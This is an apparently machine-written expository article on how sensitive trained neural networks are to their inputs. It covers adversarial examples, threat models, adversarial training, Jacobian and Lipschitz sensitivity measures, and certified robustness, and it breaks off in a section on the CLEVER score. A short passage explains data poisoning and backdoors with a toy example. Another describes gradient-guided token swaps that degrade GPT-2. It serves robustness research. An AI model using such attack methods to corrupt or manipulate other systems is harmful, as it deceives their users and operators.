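# Sensitivity of trained neural networks to input data and their vulnerability to manipulation

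## What a trained network is and the two ways data can change its behaviour

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Such networks sort photographs, recognise speech, screen files for malware and write chatbot replies. Even networks that are accurate on ordinary inputs can be fragile. Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and anyone who plants material among the training examples may change what the finished network does.

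Security is the obvious reason to measure this fragility, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two others. The first is that random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case can find failures that random testing would miss. The second is that the gap between people and machines is worth studying for its own sake, since small changes to the input can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

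### How examples set the weights

A network consists of units, which engineers also call neurons. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A popular choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. Units that read the same list of numbers form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the notation of Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a layer computes

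$$x^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell)}x^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ (with $x^{(0)}$ the input itself), $W^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights, $b^{(\ell)}$ is the list of biases and $\sigma$ is the ReLU or a similar function. The last layer leaves out $\sigma$. In a classifier it produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

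A toy network has all these parts. Its input is a picture of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and its task is to name the brighter side. Unit A has weights 1 and −1.1, unit B has weights −1 and 1.1, and the biases are zero. The score for "left" is ten times A's activation, and the score for "right" is ten times B's. Given the picture (0.6, 0.5), unit A computes 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05. Unit B gets −0.05, which the ReLU turns into 0. The scores are 0.5 and 0, so the network correctly answers "left". An ideal network would have 1 where this one has 1.1, but this network still gives the correct answer on most pictures.

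A real network's weights are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights and uses a collection of inputs with their correct answers. A loss function turns each error into a number. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class, so it grows as that probability falls. In the toy network, scores of 0.5 and 0 correspond to probabilities of about 62% and 38%, and the loss is 0.47.

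An algorithm called backpropagation then computes, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh examples until the loss stops falling or the training budget runs out. Petersen and Zech note that this process is not generally guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

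Language models fit the same description. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the "classes" are all the tokens that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a design whose attention mechanism lets some parts of the text influence the result more than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains this in more detail.

In this procedure, the designer specifies the architecture, the examples and the error to be reduced, but does not write down a rule for telling a cat from a dog. The rules that the network ends up using are spread across its weights. This is what opaque training means. The weights are not secret, since anyone with the file can print them all, but according to Petersen and Zech, linear steps and non-linear functions alternate so many times that knowing the weights often does not explain the output.

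Researchers disagree about how opaque trained networks are. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire and labelled a "working hypothesis", argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

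Two leading teams have moved away from the larger goal of reverse-engineering a whole network. Smith reported this change at Google DeepMind in December 2025 (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Lindsey (2026) described a similar one at Anthropic a year later (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what makes one neuron respond is not enough to predict how the network will treat an untried input, so for now researchers have to measure its response.

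### Changed activations and changed weights

"Input data" can mean the examples a network is trained on or the inputs it receives in use. Training examples change the network's weights. In use, the weights stay fixed and each new input produces new activations.

Suppose someone dims the left pixel of the toy network's picture by 0.03 and brightens the right one by 0.03, so that the picture becomes (0.57, 0.53). The left side is still brighter. Unit A's total is now 0.57 − 0.583, which is negative, so A switches off and B switches on with an activation of 0.013. The scores become 0 and 0.13, and the answer flips to "right". The weights have not changed, so the alteration does not affect how the network handles the next picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer.

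Now suppose that someone leaves the picture at (0.6, 0.5) and adds it to the training data with the false label "right". One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001, lowers A's first weight from 1 to about 0.996 and its second from −1.1 to about −1.103, and makes its bias slightly negative. The score for "left" on this picture drops from 0.5 to about 0.4. The score also changes for every other picture that switches A on, including pictures the attacker has never seen. Researchers call such tampering data poisoning. If it plants a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, the result is a backdoor.

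The two cases are easy to confuse in language models because the same document can appear in a prompt or in the training data. A web page pasted into a prompt changes the activations for that conversation but not the weights, however strongly it affects the reply. If the page is in the training set, it changes the weights slightly and may affect replies to people who never mention it. Testing how a model responds to the page in a prompt gives no evidence about how training on it would affect the model.

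### The 2013 finding

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the modern study of the first kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although they looked like the originals.

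On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an optimised change averaging about 0.06 per pixel (as a root mean square, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but about half were still classified correctly, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

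Altered images that fool one network can also fool another trained on different images, but how often they do depends on the size of the changes. To test whether such flaws are particular to each network, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and showed one network the altered images made for another. The smallest changes that fooled the original network produced an error of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error to 43%, while noise of that size gave 2.7%. In the opposite direction, the enlarged changes produced an error of 27%.

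These experiments are old, and the networks in the transfer test had two modest hidden layers, so their error rates are of little use for judging current systems. The idea was not wholly new either, since Petersen and Zech note that earlier work had studied adversarial examples for other kinds of machine learning. But researchers still use the same experimental method: they hold the weights fixed, search for a harmful change of a stated size, and compare it with random noise of the same size.

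### Choices that come before any measurement

To assess how robust a network is, one must first specify an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues call this specification a threat model and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or edit the network's weights directly.

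An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malware filter, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care much about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious. What the attacker can alter depends on the domain, and could be pixels in an image, words in a prompt or documents in a training set. The sensible limit on these changes also depends on the domain. For training documents, it might be the number altered or their share of the whole set. For malware, the size of the change may not matter as long as the altered program still does its damage.

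For images, the limit is usually set on a norm, which measures the size of a whole perturbation as a single number. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation in the toy example, (−0.03, +0.03), has an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0009), or about 0.042. A perturbation of (0.042, 0) has about the same L2 norm but a larger L-infinity norm, 0.042. An L-infinity limit therefore lets every pixel value change a little at once, while an L2 limit allows a larger change to one value if the others stay the same.

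An L-infinity limit of 8/255, about 0.031, recurs throughout the literature. Image files commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each colour value of each pixel move by at most eight steps up or down. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It uses 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 for L2 tests on CIFAR-10. These limits come from earlier work, which set them so that the true label should stay the same.

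The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different kinds of change. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit, however, would allow a single number to change by half its range. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its norm and limit.

Carlini and colleagues concede that neither norm is a good model of what a real attacker would do. They defend using them by arguing that a network that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though a network that withstands the tiny changes may still fail against realistic ones.

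The remaining choice is how much the tester knows about the network. In a white-box test the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, while in a black-box test the attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds an intermediate grey-box case and a "no-box" case with no direct access, and also counts computing effort as part of the attacker's capability. White-box tests give the most accurate picture of robustness because they permit the strongest attacks. Robustness under a white-box test carries over to attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

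### Robust accuracy, margin and adversarial training

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The toy picture (0.6, 0.5) counts as a failure at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, because changing each pixel by 0.03 flips the answer. It counts as a success at 4/255, because unit A stays on even when the worst allowed change lowers its activation from 0.05 to about 0.017.

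Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, so testers of large networks run attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. In a 2021 version of Croce and colleagues' ranking, the top CIFAR-10 network classified about 92% of unaltered images correctly, and 66.58% under the standard set of attacks at 8/255. A stronger combination of attacks lowered the second figure to 66.56%. That difference is tiny, but weak or badly tuned attacks can overstate robustness by much more. Carlini and colleagues give two related measures, the average worst-case loss within a fixed perturbation limit and the average size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

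The margin is the gap between the score of the chosen class and the score of the runner-up. For the toy picture it is 0.5. A large margin sounds reassuring, but multiplying the last layer's weights by ten would raise it to 5 without changing the answer to a single picture. Margins say something about robustness only in combination with how fast the scores change as the input changes. (Some authors also use "margin" for the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes, which is a different quantity.)

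Adversarial training tries to build robustness in, by training on inputs that a search has perturbed at each step to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard formulation. With an explicit norm limit, as in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

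Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution the examples come from, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ for its largest allowed size in the chosen norm, and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on one example with the weights held fixed. Finding that perturbation is the same problem an attacker faces. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make this worst loss small on average. In practice, each training step runs a short search for harmful perturbations, replaces the original inputs with the perturbed ones and takes an ordinary step of gradient descent.

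If the true inner maximum, meaning the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause, were small for an input, no allowed perturbation could fool the network there. Training never computes this maximum for a large network. It computes the highest loss its search found, which may be lower. A network can therefore reach a small adversarial loss either because harmful perturbations have become rare or because the search has become bad at finding them, and we cannot tell which from the training loss alone.

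## Tracing a changed input through the layers

In a small ReLU network we can follow by hand how a changed input alters the activations and, through them, the output. Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=3h_1-4h_2.$$

At the input (0.6, 0.3), h₁ is 0.3. The total for h₂ is −0.1, so that unit is off and the output is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. While h₂ is off, the network computes 3(x₁ − x₂), which rises by 3 for each unit increase in x₁ and falls by 3 for each unit increase in x₂.

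If both inputs rise by 0.1, to (0.7, 0.4), the output falls to 0.5, although those rates imply no change, since 3 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0. Unit h₁ still gives 0.3, but the total for h₂ is now +0.1, so h₂ switches on and subtracts 0.4 from the output.

The switch happens halfway along, at (0.65, 0.35), where x₁ + x₂ = 1. Up to that point the output is exactly 0.9. Beyond it the formula becomes 4 − x₁ − 7x₂, and the remaining increase of 0.05 in each input lowers the output by 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.4. The two formulas agree at the boundary, so the slopes change there but the output does not jump.

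### Linear regions and the Jacobian

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cut the plane of inputs into four linear regions, each with its own formula. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. Here it has one row because the network has one output.

| Units switched on | Output | Jacobian | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| h₁ only | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | (3, −3) | 4.24 |
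| h₂ only | 4 − 4x₁ − 4x₂ | (−4, −4) | 5.66 |
| both | 4 − x₁ − 7x₂ | (−1, −7) | 7.07 |

For any ReLU network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian is

$$J(x)=W^{(2)}D(x)\,W^{(1)},$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal table with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A deeper network has more factors of the same kind. Inside a region $D$ is constant, so the output changes by exactly $J\delta$ for a perturbation $\delta$. At a boundary an entry of $D$ flips, and the old Jacobian no longer applies.

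How far the Jacobian can be trusted therefore depends on how close the nearest boundary is. For a unit in the first layer, the distance to its boundary is its total divided by the L2 norm of its weights. For h₂ at (0.6, 0.3), that is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. The perturbation in the example has an L2 norm of 0.14, about twice that distance.

A realistic network has too many linear regions to list. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) reports that the maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers and inputs, although networks with random weights typically have far fewer. Researchers instead count the region boundaries along a path or estimate how densely they lie near the data. Many language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so they have no linear regions, and their Jacobian only approximates the effect of any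 finite change to the input.

### Average Jacobian norm and transitions

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, turned these two kinds of change into measures. For sensitivity within a region, they converted a classifier's scores into probabilities, took the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the pixels, and averaged its Frobenius norm over test images:

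$$\|J\|_F=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2}.$$

If we add independent random noise of small variance $\epsilon$ to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$. The norm therefore measures the average effect of random noise, not the worst case.

Novak and colleagues measured changes of region by following a closed path near a test image and counting how often a unit switched. The step from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.4) in the hand-worked network contains one such switch. To keep the path close to realistic pictures, they interpolated between neighbouring horizontally shifted copies of the image, using 28 copies for a handwritten digit. Neither measure requires the correct labels.

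The first experiment trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and moved the input around ellipses to test whether the network behaves differently near its training data. On random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits, the Jacobian norm was roughly constant. On ellipses through three training images, both the norm and the density of transitions dropped sharply close to each image. A sensitivity measurement therefore depends heavily on where in input space it is taken.

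In their main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks, without biases, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), varying width, depth, activation function, optimiser and other settings. They compared the networks that fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10. Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Smaller experiments on other image sets gave the same result.

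The number of transitions did not generally track the gap, because larger networks have more units that can switch. It tracked the gap more closely when the networks being compared differed in only one setting. For example, training on correct labels instead of random ones lowered the gap, the Jacobian norm and the transition count.

The Jacobian norm is harder to interpret for single images because a probability hardly changes when it is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the probability $p$ changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate of the gap between the scores. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p=0.001$, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a tiny Jacobian norm there. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images whose norms were orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, although the images with the highest norms were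 mostly misclassified.

Novak and colleagues stated that they were studying average sensitivity and ordinary test accuracy, and none of this work tested networks against attacks. Later work has partly connected region boundaries with robustness. Patel and Montúfar defined "local complexity" as the average density of boundaries around the data after adding a little random noise to the biases. A unit contributes most to this density when its total is close to zero near the data and changes quickly with the input. They proved that when the density is low, the average gradient must also be small, provided that the later layers do not amplify too strongly.

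Patel and Montúfar also trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and saw the density of regions and the average gradient fall late in training while robustness to attack rose. Humayun and colleagues had reported a similar drop in the number of regions earlier in 2024. This does not contradict the 2018 result on transitions, because a single network's number of units stays fixed during training. But the evidence is still thin. Patel and Montúfar describe other settings where the quantities changed in more complicated ways, and their proof that small gradients rule out adversarial examples covers only networks with a single input.

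### What a single norm leaves out

Two networks with the same Jacobian norm can be vulnerable to different perturbations. The Jacobian (−1, −7) from the table and the Jacobian (−5, −5) both have length 7.07. If an attacker can change one input by 0.1, the output can move by 0.7 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. If the attacker can change both inputs by 0.1, the output can move by 0.8 in the first and 1.0 in the second. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about networks that stand in for nuclear-reactor simulations, where the spread of sensitivity over the inputs, rather than its total, determines exposure to attacks that alter only a few of them.

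With thousands of inputs, the effect of a perturbation depends much more on its direction. The singular values of a Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches perturbations along a set of perpendicular directions. In a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that the last hidden layer's Jacobian had only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. If there are 15, their directions contain on average only about 0.5% of a random perturbation's squared length. If the Jacobian also stretches perturbations equally along all 15, a perturbation along one of them has about 14 times the effect of a typical random one of the same size.

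Trained networks are often sensitive to changes in only a few directions, which is a simple reason why random noise did so little damage in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. This pattern is not universal. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared four methods of training image encoders and found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions for CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE but spread evenly for Barlow Twins.

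### The XOR networks

When a network has only two inputs, a fine grid can cover the whole range of interest, so researchers don't have to choose a path or direction. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, used such a grid to study networks that compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. The networks had one hidden layer of up to six units, used the smooth function tanh in place of the ReLU, and were trained on only the four possible input pairs.

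Training can settle at many different sets of weights, and Mehta and colleagues tried to find all of them. At one setting of the penalty on large weights, they found two solutions with six hidden units. One used all six, while the other left three effectively disconnected. Both gave the right answer on all four training pairs.

They then computed the output on a grid from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.015, about 18,000 input pairs per network. They wanted a stable network to output 0 whenever the two inputs differed by at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The sparser networks, those with more weights at zero, came closer to this. Some of the others output 1 for some nearly equal inputs. But some networks were robust without being sparse.

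The grid clearly shows how each network behaves, but Mehta and colleagues judged robustness by eye from the plots and gave no score. They also did not settle whether the pattern holds in deeper networks. The study is more useful as a demonstration that networks with equally good training results can behave very differently on inputs between the training points.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

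The usual way to trace a change through a large network is to run the clean and altered inputs separately, record the activations after each layer, and subtract. In the hand-worked example, the input changes by 0.141 in L2 norm, the hidden activations change by 0.1, from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.1), and the output changes by 0.4. The absolute change therefore shrinks and then grows. The clean values have sizes 0.671, 0.3 and 0.9, so the relative change grows at every step, from 21% to 33% to 44%.

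*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that a ReLU layer can enlarge a change by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For the hidden layer here, that value is √2, which limits the change to 0.2. The unit totals do change by the full 0.2, but half of that change happens while h₂ is off.

Raw distances mislead in real networks too. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) replaced an activation vector at layer 26 of a three-billion-parameter language model with a random one and tracked the difference from the normal run. By layer 35 the distance had nearly quadrupled, from 121.8 to 466.7, but the normal activations had also grown, from 86.2 to 309.2, so the distance relative to their size rose only from 1.41 to 1.51.

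Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, made one of the broadest recent measurements of where adversarial perturbations grow. They compared clean and altered images at successive stages of four classifiers on each of three image collections. With $z_k$ for the activations at stage $k$ and $D_k$ for their number, they computed

$$d_k=\frac{\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k},\qquad A_k\approx\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k},$$

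so that $A_k$ is the growth from one stage to the next. They set an upper limit for normal growth at each stage from harmless changes: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit somewhere, against 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones.

The largest single jump made up about 70% of the sum of the growth factors. It usually came at the final step to the class scores on CIFAR-10 and between the last two main blocks of layers on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it usually came late in the two ResNet-family networks but in the first block of the two VGG networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also found a late jump in a ResNet, but in the number of active internal features.

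Dividing by $D_k$ corrects for the number of units in a layer but not for how large their activations usually are. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this problem because those changes pass through the same layers, but the 70% figure has no such correction. Also, not every successful attack causes a visible jump. About a fifth of the images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, stayed within the normal limit at every stage.

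In language models, how a change grows or shrinks across the layers depends on the type of change and how it is measured. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a small random perturbation to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. In models of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, the change grew quickly in the first few layers, then levelled off, and shrank in the last few. They traced the growth to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, counteracts the growth, while the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, carries the change onward.

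*Say What You Know* (2026) inserted material ahead of the image in the input of a model that reads both text and images, and measured the relative change inside the model at each layer. The change was 0.9% at layer 1, about 10% at layer 8 and nearly 40% at layer 16, and it peaked around layer 24. It reached 59% on average for inputs where the model was misled and 54% where it still answered correctly. The two averages were almost the same over the first 15 layers, so the size of the internal change was a poor guide to whether the answer would be wrong.

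The layer at which a change appears may be slightly more informative about whether the answer will flip. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reworded problems without changing their meaning and converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities. In three models, the probabilities for the original and reworded versions diverged about two layers earlier, on average, when the answer flipped than when it stayed the same.

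### Choosing what to change and by how much

Comparing activations position by position only makes sense if each position holds the same word in both inputs. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, point out that a typo can change how a program splits text into tokens, which shifts everything after it. Part of the measured difference then comes from comparing different words. Replacing one token with another avoids this. Chan and colleagues also left out the five most variable coordinates when comparing activations, because a few very large coordinates can dominate a similarity score.

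A large step may cross many boundaries, while with a very small one, the measurement may reflect rounding error. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, along directions with very different singular values. At a step of 0.1, the perturbations' growth through the layers broadly followed the singular values. At 10⁻¹⁰, perturbations in all directions grew alike because rounding errors dominated. Repeating a measurement at several step sizes is an easy way to check for these problems.

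Testing only random perturbations is the more serious mistake, because a network can look stable when the tests have missed its few sensitive directions. Chan and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the tokens in passages given to GPT-2, an older language model. At the same positions, they substituted either random tokens or tokens chosen to raise the loss. The average loss per token was 3.92 on clean text, 8.52 after random replacement and 11.03 after chosen replacement. The chosen tokens also disturbed the internal activations more than the random ones did.

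To choose each token, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 candidates, ran the model on each and kept the most harmful. When they shortlisted only one candidate, and so relied on the gradient alone, the loss was only 8.91, barely above random. Swapping a whole token is a large step, so the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss after the swap, as in the hand-worked example.

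## Measuring local sensitivity and bounding it

Trying out perturbations can prove that a network is fragile but never that it is safe, because an untried perturbation may still work. To rule out every perturbation below some size, we need a limit on how fast the output can change. The usual one is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

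The Lipschitz constant is global if $x$ and $x'$ can lie anywhere, and local if both must stay within a stated distance of one input. In L2 norms, it equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian anywhere in the region.

In the hand-worked network with four linear regions, the longest Jacobian has length 7.07, so that is the global constant. Within a distance of 0.07 of the input (0.6, 0.3), only h₁ is on, and the local constant is 4.24. A slightly larger neighbourhood includes points where both units are on, and the local constant rises to 7.07. Interpreting a local constant therefore requires knowing its radius.

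### Bounds from the weights and estimates from data

A large network has too many linear regions to list, but its weights give an upper bound on its global Lipschitz constant. A ReLU layer stretches a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, so multiplying these values across the layers gives the bound. For the hand-worked network, the bound is √2 × 5 ≈ 7.07, which happens to equal the true constant.

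The product is usually far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer's matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs of layers, the bound would be 10²⁰ and the true constant would still be 1. The bound is too large because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most.

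In real networks, the upper bound on sensitivity can be far larger than the sensitivity measured on data. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) reports upper bounds between 10¹² and 10²³ for its image classifiers, calculated by multiplying their weight norms. The largest gradient norm over the test images was usually close to 1 and never above 14.

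The smaller figures are not upper bounds, because the gradient may be much larger between the test images than on them. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over a data set can be a gross underestimate. The true constant lies between the two figures, which differ by at least ten orders of magnitude.

Their results also show that the data estimate can rank networks wrongly. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had a largest gradient of 13.7, and attacks fooled it with a median L2 perturbation of 0.09. A network trained with a penalty on its gradients had a largest gradient of 2.14 and a median perturbation of 0.31. Another penalised network was harder to fool, with a median of 0.48, even though its largest gradient was 8.93. Its average gradient, 0.47, was higher even than the undefended network's 0.37.

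### The certified radius

Given a true upper bound $L$, a short argument turns it into a guarantee. Let $m$ be the margin on some input. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the list of scores by some $\Delta$, whose L2 norm is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The lead of the chosen class $c$ over another class $j$ shrinks by $\Delta_j-\Delta_c$. The difference between two entries of a list is at most √2 times the list's L2 norm, so the lead is still at least $m-\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

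$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 2, the radius is 1.41 if $L=1$ and 0.014 if $L=100$. With a bound of 10¹² on $L$, it is about 10⁻¹², which is too small to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the theorem for general norms.

Rescaling the last layer's weights changes the raw margin but not the radius, because it multiplies $m$ and $L$ by the same factor. The formula can still give a radius that is smaller than necessary. In the toy network that identifies the brighter side of a two-pixel picture, $L$ is 14.9 and the margin for the picture (0.6, 0.5) is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.024. Bounding the gap between the two scores directly gives a larger radius. The gap is 10x₁ − 11x₂ everywhere, which also has a slope of 14.9, so the radius is 0.5/14.9 = 0.034, exactly the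 distance to the nearest misclassified picture.

Certified networks avoid the huge products by keeping every layer's norm small from the start. One way is to make the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them and the product of the norms is 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work, that the resulting certificates take little compute, because one run of the network gives the margin and one division then gives the radius.

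The cost is accuracy. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Here are three CIFAR-10 networks, AOL from 2022, SLL from 2023 and BRONet from 2025, with L2 radii:

| Network | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
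| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

The BRONet figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) and the others from *LipNeXt* (2026). BRONet scores ten points higher than AOL on unaltered images but six points lower at the largest radius. The BRONet paper attributes part of the difficulty to limited capacity, because a network whose slope cannot exceed 1 cannot easily produce large margins.

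*LipNeXt* extended the approach to networks with more than a billion parameters. It reports a gain of about 8 percentage points on ImageNet at a radius of 1, and the best results on nearly every CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet measure, although AOL is still ahead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255. However, among LipNeXt networks trained on extra generated images, the larger ones did better on unaltered images but had lower certified accuracy.

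These radii are small. The largest, 108/255, is about 0.42, a little under the L2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for attacks. Converted to the L-infinity norm, it guarantees safety only against changes of about 2/255 per pixel value, because small changes to all 3,072 values add up. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 cut BRONet's accuracy to 21%. Networks built for L-infinity certificates do better at that limit, but the best in the same comparison certified only 35.3% of images, with 52.0% accuracy on unaltered ones. The 2021 network at the top of the RobustBench list kept about 67% accuracy under attack, but there is no proof that a better attack would fail.

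For L2 perturbations, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names one other approach as equally current: randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network picks the top class with probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the next class with probability $p_B$, the radius is

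$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, it is 1.16. This works with any classifier and needs no Lipschitz constant. But the tester has to estimate the probabilities from many noisy runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it covers the noisy vote rather than the original network.

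### CLEVER and masked gradients

Most networks in use have no built-in bound. For these, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the certified radius from samples. Let $g$ be the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of some other class. They proved that no perturbation smaller than

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{g(x_0)}{\max_{x\in B(x_0,R)}\|\nabla g(x)\|_q},\;R\Big)$$

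can make the other class overtake, where $B(x_0,R)$ is the set of points within distance $R$ of the input $x_0$. The norm on the gradient depends on the norm on the perturbation: $q=2$ for L2, and $q=1$ for L-infinity. This is the same idea as bounding the gap in the toy network, with a local constant in place of a global one.

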